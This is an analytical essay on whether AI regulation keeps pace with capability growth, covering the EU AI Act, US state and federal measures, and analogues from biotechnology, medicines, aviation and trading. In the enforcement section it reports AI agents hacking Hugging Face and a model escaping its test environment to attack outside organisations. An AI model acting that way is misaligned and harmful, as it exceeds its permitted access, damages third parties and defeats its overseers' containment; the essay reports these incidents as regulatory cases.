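Evaluators have to keep up with many releases. The investor Tunguz (2026) counts three very large models that different companies released or previewed between 15 and 19 July. AISI's July study covered two open-weight models. Anthropic had four successive Mythos models between April and November.

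It is hard to tell how much harm the spread has already done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws, as the moment when the risks started to materialise. But many of those flaws came to light because defenders were looking for them, and Lambert thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. If those reports are right, capable attackers did not wait for open-weight models at the level of Mythos Preview before using AI in this way.

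### The dispute over diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's effects will take decades, because they depend on people and organizations adopting it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites their review of about 50 systems that predict things about individuals, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems still used simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complicated models are harder to check and mistakes in these fields are serious.

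In other cases, the need to reorganise work slows a technology's spread. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

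Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that counting users shows how quickly a technology has spread. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive and some chatbots are free, and the count includes people who ask a chatbot one question a month. Their August 2024 figure for generative AI use, 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, equals 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers.

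User numbers have grown a lot since then. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems. They estimated that over 50% of the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By September OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. These totals do not measure how much of their work people do with AI, so they cannot settle the argument about how intensively people use it.

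The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a system that predicts sepsis, while its doctors can open a chatbot on their own phones. In one study, 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group also cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week.

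It adds that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. Amazon transformed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it, and an official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in a single session.

These surveys show that a technology can enter high-stakes work without any institution approving it, but not how often doctors changed a treatment because of what they read. Asking a chatbot to check a plan also gives it much less control than letting it run a ward. Both sides may be right about the same hospitals, because individuals can start making new kinds of mistakes within months, as lawyers did when they cited court cases that a chatbot had invented, while the productivity gains come only after the organisation changes how it works.

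The boldest adopters determine how soon an effect arrives if a few of them are enough to cause it. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a handful of these could affect everyone else. But if a few firms replace most of their staff with AI and the rest change slowly, total employment also changes slowly, at least until those few firms take their competitors' customers.

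### Slow risks and fast ones

The evidence best supports Narayanan and Kapoor on employment and on how institutions such as courts, schools and hospitals work. Large effects in these areas require many separate organisations to change, so governments will probably have years to see them developing. The main uncertainty is whether much more capable AI would require less reorganisation than electricity did. Employers might not need to redesign their workplaces for an AI system that can learn a job the way a new employee does.

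Misuse by a few people is much faster, because it requires only access. In hacking, open-weight models have recently matched leading closed models after four to seven months. That figure doesn't apply directly to biological weapons, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests. An attacker who downloads a capable model still has to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory, which could take many months. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, and protecting people against a new pathogen would take longer than the two weeks a software patch might take.

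How quickly harm reaches ordinary users depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people within three days of its release, so a dangerous flaw in how it talked to users could have reached many of them almost at once. Effects that build up over months of conversation, such as emotional dependence, would take longer to appear and even longer for researchers to trace.

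The fastest risks arise inside the developer, before release. Staff across the company got an early version of Mythos Preview as soon as it passed the 24-hour review that followed its completion. Misuse can also begin at this stage if someone steals the weights. An agency that first heard of the model on 7 April would have missed six weeks in which it could have begun warning power companies and hospitals. Those six weeks are part of a head start over open-weight models that currently totals about eight months.

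## Whether AI lawmaking has kept pace

Legislatures have taken longer than those eight months to regulate frontier AI. California, one of the fastest, took about twelve months to bring a bill into force, and the European Union took more than four years.

A slow legislature can still be prepared for an unexpected development if a law already in force is broad enough to cover it. Judging whether lawmaking has kept pace therefore requires knowing how long each law took and whether it still fitted the technology when it took effect.

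### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, sorting AI systems by their intended use. The proposal would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Most other systems would have faced light rules or none.

Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. A model that can screen job applicants, write software and answer chemistry questions has no single purpose, so this scheme did not cover it until someone built it into a particular product.

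| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
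| December 2027 | Most high-risk duties begin, after a postponement | 79 |

The negotiators had partly anticipated systems like ChatGPT. National governments had discussed general-purpose systems since 2021, and the position they adopted a week after ChatGPT's release would have extended some of the high-risk duties to these systems, but left the details for later. Parliament proposed rules for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators were still arguing over them in the final weeks. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties, with extra ones for the most capable models.

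The EU might have produced a worse law if it had moved faster. If Parliament and the governments had agreed within 18 months, by October 2022, the Act would probably have contained few rules for the models that now matter most.

The provisions about conduct have lasted well. The 2021 proposal already required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and to label deepfakes, and both duties became more useful after ChatGPT was released. The list of high-risk uses went out of date faster. The Commission can add uses to it by a *delegated act*, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object. In 2023 Parliament wanted to let the Commission add new areas as well, which Emborg favoured, but the final Act allows only new uses within the eight areas already listed. Adding a use in any other area still requires ordinary legislation. The compute threshold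 for the most capable models is also going out of date, though the Commission can change that by delegated act too.

The duties on developers of the most capable models are more open-ended. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice completed in July 2025 names four risks, but companies that sign it must also look for others. The Act deals with unexpected capabilities mainly by making developers responsible for this search, though they can still miss risks they do not think of.

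The high-risk rules are the oldest part of the Act and will be the last to apply. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. It did so mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply. A program that ranks job applicants raises much the same legal problems today as it did in 2021, so unpredictable capabilities explain little of this delay.

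### What a 160-fold increase means

The EU took a little over 51 months to get from the proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models. If METR's time horizon had doubled every seven months throughout, it would have grown about 160-fold by then and about 530-fold by August 2026, when the Commission could enforce the duties.

These figures describe capability, mostly in software. A model that can do 160-minute programming tasks is not 160 times as dangerous as one that can do one-minute tasks. The danger may hardly change for years and then rise sharply when a model can complete the last difficult step of an attack.

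The figures also do not measure how far the law had fallen behind, because laws do not necessarily become outdated as models improve. A duty to label deepfakes still applies when models get better, and a compute threshold can become outdated even if the best models do not improve. A better measure would be the number of serious harms that the law fails to cover. By that measure, the EU's gap was wide in November 2022 and had narrowed by August 2025, even though models had improved enormously.

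### The first enforcement cases

The EU's enforcement powers were tested almost immediately. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August. It then requested information from both companies because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

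Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations into the two companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing their replies. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that a company that broke the AI Act's rules could have to pay €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

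On that schedule, the cases would open five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is slow compared with the two weeks it takes to fix a software flaw, but no legislature could have written a new law as quickly.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text gives this view some support, because developers of the most capable models must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks out of a simulation and hacks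 a real company has arguably been tested in those conditions, even if nobody intended it.

The uncertainty arises because the Commission modelled the Act on European product safety rules, which mostly apply when a company puts goods on the market. This suits household appliances, which pose little risk to outsiders before they are sold, but an AI model could break into other companies' computers before its release. If the companies' reading of the exemption prevails, the Act will largely miss the stage at which the fastest risks arise. Under the Commission's reading, a broad duty would cover an event that nobody described when legislators wrote it.

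### Disclosure laws in three American states

California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so the state took almost two years from its first attempt to having a law in force. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

Illinois was working on its frontier AI safety law by early 2026, and the governor signed it in July. The first duties start in January 2027, but the requirements for safety frameworks and audits don't start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

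The three laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California. Illinois will also require regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California has a similar requirement, so both states directly address internal use, which EU law may or may not cover.

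These laws make developers disclose what they find, so legislators do not have to predict capabilities. But legislators still had to define an incident, and a definition can leave out important events. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. An agent that hacked another company without hurting anybody might not qualify under that heading, although a disclosure law should collect such early warnings. California's technology department can recommend better definitions every year, but legislators would have to adopt them.

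None of the three states can block a model for being dangerous. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*. That is a small sum for the companies subject to the law's main duties, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

However, Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states' laws have created a national standard in practice, since developers operate their models across the country. Illinois also saved time by copying the other two states. It borrowed many of its core duties from them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

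### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. New models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution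 of fixes. It expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

Whether the order applies to a model depends on a test result, so agencies can raise or lower the threshold without waiting for Congress. But the tests cover only hacking. If a model were unexpectedly good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, the order would not apply to it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, which seems sensible because outsiders cannot tell when a secret test has become too easy.

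The order would have made little difference to Mythos Preview, the model that prompted it. Partners got the model on 7 April. Thirty days earlier, on 8 March, Anthropic's staff had already been using it widely for 12 days, and government organisations tested it that month without the order. The order would matter more with a less cooperative developer, but that developer could decline to take part.

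Presidents can also undo executive orders quickly. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on AI, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office. A company deciding whether to build a compliance team has reason to take a statute more seriously than an executive order.

### Three proposals in Congress

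Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Members of both parties introduced one of that summer's proposals, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it to remove that part.

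*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals from the week of 4 December, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally.

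The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest on unknown capabilities. It would let the government's AI testing centre require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it uses to develop them. Such limits should make unexpected jumps in capability smaller, whatever the new skills turn out to be. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so a company would bear some of the cost of its models' unexpected behaviour.

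The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the president signed the bill. In that time, the time horizon would grow about 6-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 32-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months, as recently reported. Some of that delay is hard to avoid because the government would have to hire and train evaluators.

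| Measure | Time from proposal to force | What it does about unknown capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 51 months from the Act's proposal; 63 to enforcement | Developers of the most capable models must look for serious risks |
| California, SB 53 | 12 months | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | About 22 months | Much the same as California |
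| Illinois, SB 315 | About 1 year for the first duties, 2 for audits | The same, with outside audits |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In force when signed | Secret tests, for hacking only |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending since July 2026 | Outside evaluation and a power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Pending since December 2026 | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft; most measures would start 18 months after passage | Tests before internal use, and possible limits on capability growth |

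### Regulators that did not wait for a new law

Some agencies have acted much faster with powers they already had. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. The authority relied on a law the EU adopted in 2016.

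Nikhil Rathi, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, wants regulators to act ahead of legislation more often. In a speech covered in PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026), he said that legislation "will never keep up" and that regulators might have to act first. Buy-now-pay-later companies stayed outside the authority's remit for about six years, but Rathi said the authority had not taken another six years to react. It is also exploring the use of AI agents to monitor markets faster.

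An agency can act this quickly only where an older law gives it some authority. Data protection law covers what a chatbot does with personal information, and financial law covers an AI system that manipulates a market. Neither gives anyone clear authority to stop the release of a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

Voluntary agreements can also take effect faster than statutes. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors should therefore be in place a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies can back out, and the auditors have no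 deadline for finishing their work.

### Why the laws took so long

People most often attribute lags in AI lawmaking to *technical surprise*, and China offers a fairly clear example. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how Chinese regulators issued rules for "deep synthesis", which covers technologies such as deepfakes, five days before ChatGPT appeared. They soon needed broader rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the first set was issued. Neuillé considers the earlier rules obsolete, but this is an overstatement because the later rules still rely on them for labelling images and video. The episode suggests that a government that can issue rules quickly can respond to a technical surprise in less than a year. Chinese regulators did not have to win over an opposition party first, so their speed does not show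 how quickly a parliament could act.

Lobbying has affected the content of rules at least as much as their timing. Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The delay lasted only 12 days, but the maximum time the government could have with a model fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed order. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

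Illinois legislators also changed their bill after hearing from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, and moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028. Some of the changes probably improved the bill, such as those clarifying what an audit should include and who was qualified to do one. Governor JB Pritzker said in the Daily Herald that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

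*Party politics* is the largest obstacle in Congress. Republicans held the presidency and both houses in September 2026, so divided government could not explain the lack of a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that neither party had settled on a plan. Trump called the issue a "hoax", House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and Senate leaders doubted that they would find time for a vote. Government will be divided from January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

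*Competition between governments* can both slow and speed AI lawmaking. Johnson argued that a moratorium on AI development would hand the lead to China, and France and Germany had their own AI companies to consider when they resisted binding European rules. Within the United States, federal and state politicians have spent much of their effort on the question of who should regulate AI. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But the wish to regulate first also produces laws. Neuillé thinks governments that are behind in the technology hope to gain influence by regulating it early, and three American states passed similar laws within ten months of each other.

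*Lack of staff and expertise* matters most after a law has passed. It delayed the EU's technical standards and accounts for some of the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act. Neuillé traces part of the problem to AI's private development. Officials understood the early internet because governments funded and shaped it, whereas private companies have built modern AI almost entirely with their own money. Governments can fix this by hiring, but that takes time and AI companies pay far better.

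### How much delay would remain if AI were predictable

Of the roughly 63 months between the EU's proposal of the AI Act and the start of enforcement for its general-purpose rules, negotiators spent 32 reaching agreement. Legal review, translation and final votes took almost 8 more. Legislators set aside the other 24 as transition periods to give companies and officials time to prepare. About half the delay therefore came after negotiators had agreed on the general-purpose rules.

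ChatGPT was released 12 months before the agreement on the EU's AI Act. Even if the surprise caused all of those 12 months, which is unlikely because the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, it would account for about a fifth of the total time. The EU's general data protection law also suggests that lawmaking is slow without such surprises. It took 76 months from its proposal in 2012 until it applied in 2018, though the technology it regulated was far less surprising than AI. The US Congress has debated a general privacy law for more than twenty years without passing one.

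Better foresight would have improved the AI Act's contents more than its timing. If the Commission had known in April 2021 how AI would develop, it could have included general-purpose models from the start and written clearer rules on internal testing. Companies' duties would probably still not have begun until about 2025.

This estimate may understate the effect of unpredictability, because uncertainty about the technology also contributes to the political disagreement. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency, which made it hard to persuade them that it needed more than a hands-off approach. If they had been certain that a model would find thousands of serious software flaws in 2026, some would surely have acted sooner.

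Events since April 2026 give some idea of how much certainty about a risk affects the government's response. The announcement of Mythos Preview that month removed most of the doubt about AI's hacking ability, and an administration that had resisted AI rules issued an order within eight weeks. By December, members of Congress were proposing powers to block models, which hardly anyone there had supported a year earlier, but none of those proposals had come to a vote.

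## What the regulation of other technologies shows

The US Congress has previously debated a frightening new technology without passing a law. In 1977 its members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species, but none reached the floor of either house. However, American researchers were already working under detailed safety rules, which the agency that funded much of their work had issued the year before.

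People on every side of the AI debate cite history like this. Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to automated bug-finding tools. A single precedent can support almost any policy, so it helps to compare several with different outcomes.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One version of the experiment would have put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Another biologist phoned Berg to object to putting genes from a tumour virus into a gut bacterium. Nobody knew whether doing so was dangerous, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

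*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how quickly the field then moved. In 1972 a researcher isolated an enzyme that cut DNA in a way that let pieces from different sources stick together. By June 1973 two laboratories had used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

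In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a comparison of four technologies for the research organisation RAND, reports that laboratories in universities and industry all complied. That claim comes from Berg, who had an interest in the pause looking successful, but nobody seems to have produced a counterexample.

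About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with safeguards. Four or five voted against, including James Watson, who had helped to start the pause. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. This was about 20 months after the scientists' first collective warning, and no legislature had been involved.

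NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required *biological containment*, an idea from Asilomar. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use bacteria weakened so that sunlight or bile would kill them outside the laboratory. This was a clever response to uncertainty because the bacteria would probably die whatever the new gene did.

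The rules soon looked too strict. In June 1977 experts agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, into a dangerous germ. NIH did not relax the guidelines until December 1978. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main problem may have been the lack of a clear process for revision. Without one, a proposal to change the guidelines could look like an attempt to break them.

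The December 1978 version of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research included a process for revising them. Anyone could propose a change, NIH published it at least 30 days before a meeting, and the committee debated it in public and voted. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main changes. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

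This is an early example of planned adaptation at the speed AI regulation would need. Quarterly revision was possible because most of the changes were small and a standing committee already understood the subject. The committee's job was also easier than an AI regulator's would be, because most of the new evidence allowed it to relax rules, which upsets fewer of the people who have to follow them than tightening them would.

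By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant organisms without anyone demonstrating a hazard. Walters estimates that the rules set research back by two or three years at most. They also slowed the search for evidence, because they forbade some experiments that could have shown whether the danger was real.

NIH could enforce its rules because it controlled researchers' grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. It could not penalise companies this way, though most chose to comply with its rules. AI developers do not depend on government grants, so a funding agency could not use grants to enforce rules on them.

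Agreement among scientists was less reliable in a later case. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 appeared, leading researchers called for a pause on editing human embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Vermeer notes that more people had a stake in this field than in recombinant DNA research in 1974, that commercial interests were larger, and that the disputes were about ethics as well as safety. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development was even less effective, and many of its signatories ignored it.

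### Medicines

Until 1962 an American company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*. The German maker of thalidomide sold it as a sleeping pill, and neither the company nor its customers knew it could injure a foetus. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of resulting birth defects at more than ten thousand worldwide.

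Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide, so it never went on general sale in the United States. About 20,000 American patients still took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. The law at the time let Kelsey block a drug whose particular danger nobody had predicted, but only because she noticed a problem in the application and persisted.

In October 1962, Congress required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked and required the FDA to approve each drug before anyone could sell it. Congress acted within a year of the thalidomide scandal because it had a bill ready. According to the FDA's history, Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices, weak studies and exaggerated advertising. The scandal led Congress to pass reforms that went well beyond the problem with thalidomide, which was unsafe but which nobody doubted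 worked as a sleeping pill.

Drug trials remain useful for a long time because a drug's molecule does not change after approval, whereas an AI model can change after its evaluation. Doctors may prescribe the drug for new purposes, but a tablet sold ten years later contains the same substance as the ones in the trial.

Waiting for full trials also causes deaths, so in 1992 the FDA created a faster route called *accelerated approval*. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

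These trials have often been late. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* gives figures from a 2022 investigation by the US health department's inspector general. Companies had completed the confirmatory trials for 139 of 278 accelerated approvals, taking four years on average. Another 35 drugs had come off the market, leaving just over a third of the approvals without a result. The inspector general estimated that two public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue, according to MedCity News. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over the trials in December 2022.

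HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* explains that a controversial Alzheimer's drug prompted the investigation. In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, HHS OIG found three that raised concerns. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers, and two of the drugs are now off the market.

Accelerated drug approval resembles the proposal to release an AI model whose risks are uncertain, monitor it, and decide later whether to relax the conditions. A company already selling its product has little reason to hurry a study that might force it to stop. An AI regulator could discourage such delays by making permission expire unless the developer supplied the promised evidence, but this would work only for models that run on the developer's own servers.

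### Aviation

The US government has certified aircraft designs since 1927. Manufacturers use calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that a design meets detailed standards. Investigators study every serious accident, and regulators use their findings to improve the rules. Because an airliner model may stay in production for decades, a lesson from one crash can protect passengers for a long time.

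This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as originally designed, and some of the officials assessing its safety did not learn of the change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and it let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

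The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly, and the crash killed 189 people. The agency then estimated that without a correction the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years. It allowed flights to continue while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second one in Ethiopia killed 157 people.

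The technology's unpredictability explains little of this. Engineers have known for decades that sensors fail, and specialists who understood the final design could have foreseen the danger. The FAA could legally demand the information and refuse certification, but it depended on the company to tell it what mattered. Readers of METR's October 2026 assessment depend on Anthropic in a similar way, although METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic removed.

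Once governments decided to act, they acted quickly. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and most other countries had already done so by then. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating safety certification to manufacturers. Governments could ground every one of these aircraft because airlines operate them openly from known airports.

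The FAA treated small drones differently. Manufacturers were producing new models far too quickly for the agency to certify each one as it would an airliner. Congress told it in 2012 to bring drones into American airspace by September 2015, and its main rule took effect in August 2016, nearly a year late. The rule did not require the aircraft to be certified. It limited commercial drones to 55 pounds and, in most cases, to daylight flights below 400 feet, within the pilot's sight and away from bystanders. Pilots had to pass a written test, and the FAA could waive many of the limits.

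These limits kept the possible damage small even though the agency knew little about how people would use drones or how often they would crash. The agency relaxed them slowly. It allowed some routine flights at night and over people in 2021, and it did not propose a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight until August 2025. The same approach could suit AI agents. A regulator might at first allow them to work only with limited permissions and on systems where mistakes do little harm. But this approach mainly restrains people who obey the law, and someone who wants to attack a crowd with a drone will ignore the height limit.

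### Electronic trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The Dow Jones index was briefly down by about 1,000 points, or 9%, on the day. No economic news explained the collapse.

The market regulators' joint report on the flash crash of May 2010, published that September, traced the crash to a large investment firm's use of a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future value of an index. The program set its pace of selling by the volume of trading, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

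Each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. The danger came from how the programs interacted, which nobody had tested, and testing each program separately would not have revealed it. AI agents from different companies could produce similar surprises when they trade, negotiate or share computers.

An automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly sold for a penny. The rules for halting the whole market, introduced after the 1987 crash, did not apply because the market had not fallen far enough.

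Within five weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule requiring exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% in five minutes. From 2013, exchanges replaced these pauses with moving limits that stop most trades too far from the recent price. On 24 August 2015, the new system produced nearly 1,300 halts, some of which made it harder for traders to work out what funds were worth, so the exchanges adjusted the system again. Regulators had also tightened the rules for halting the whole market, and those halts took effect four times in March 2020.

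Computers apply these halts within moments, so no regulator has to recognise a crisis first. The halts also did not depend on regulators understanding the first crisis completely. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation and nearly five years to charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing false orders that they thought had contributed. They also had difficulty reconstructing the day's trading. In 2012 they ordered the industry to build a complete record of orders, but brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020.

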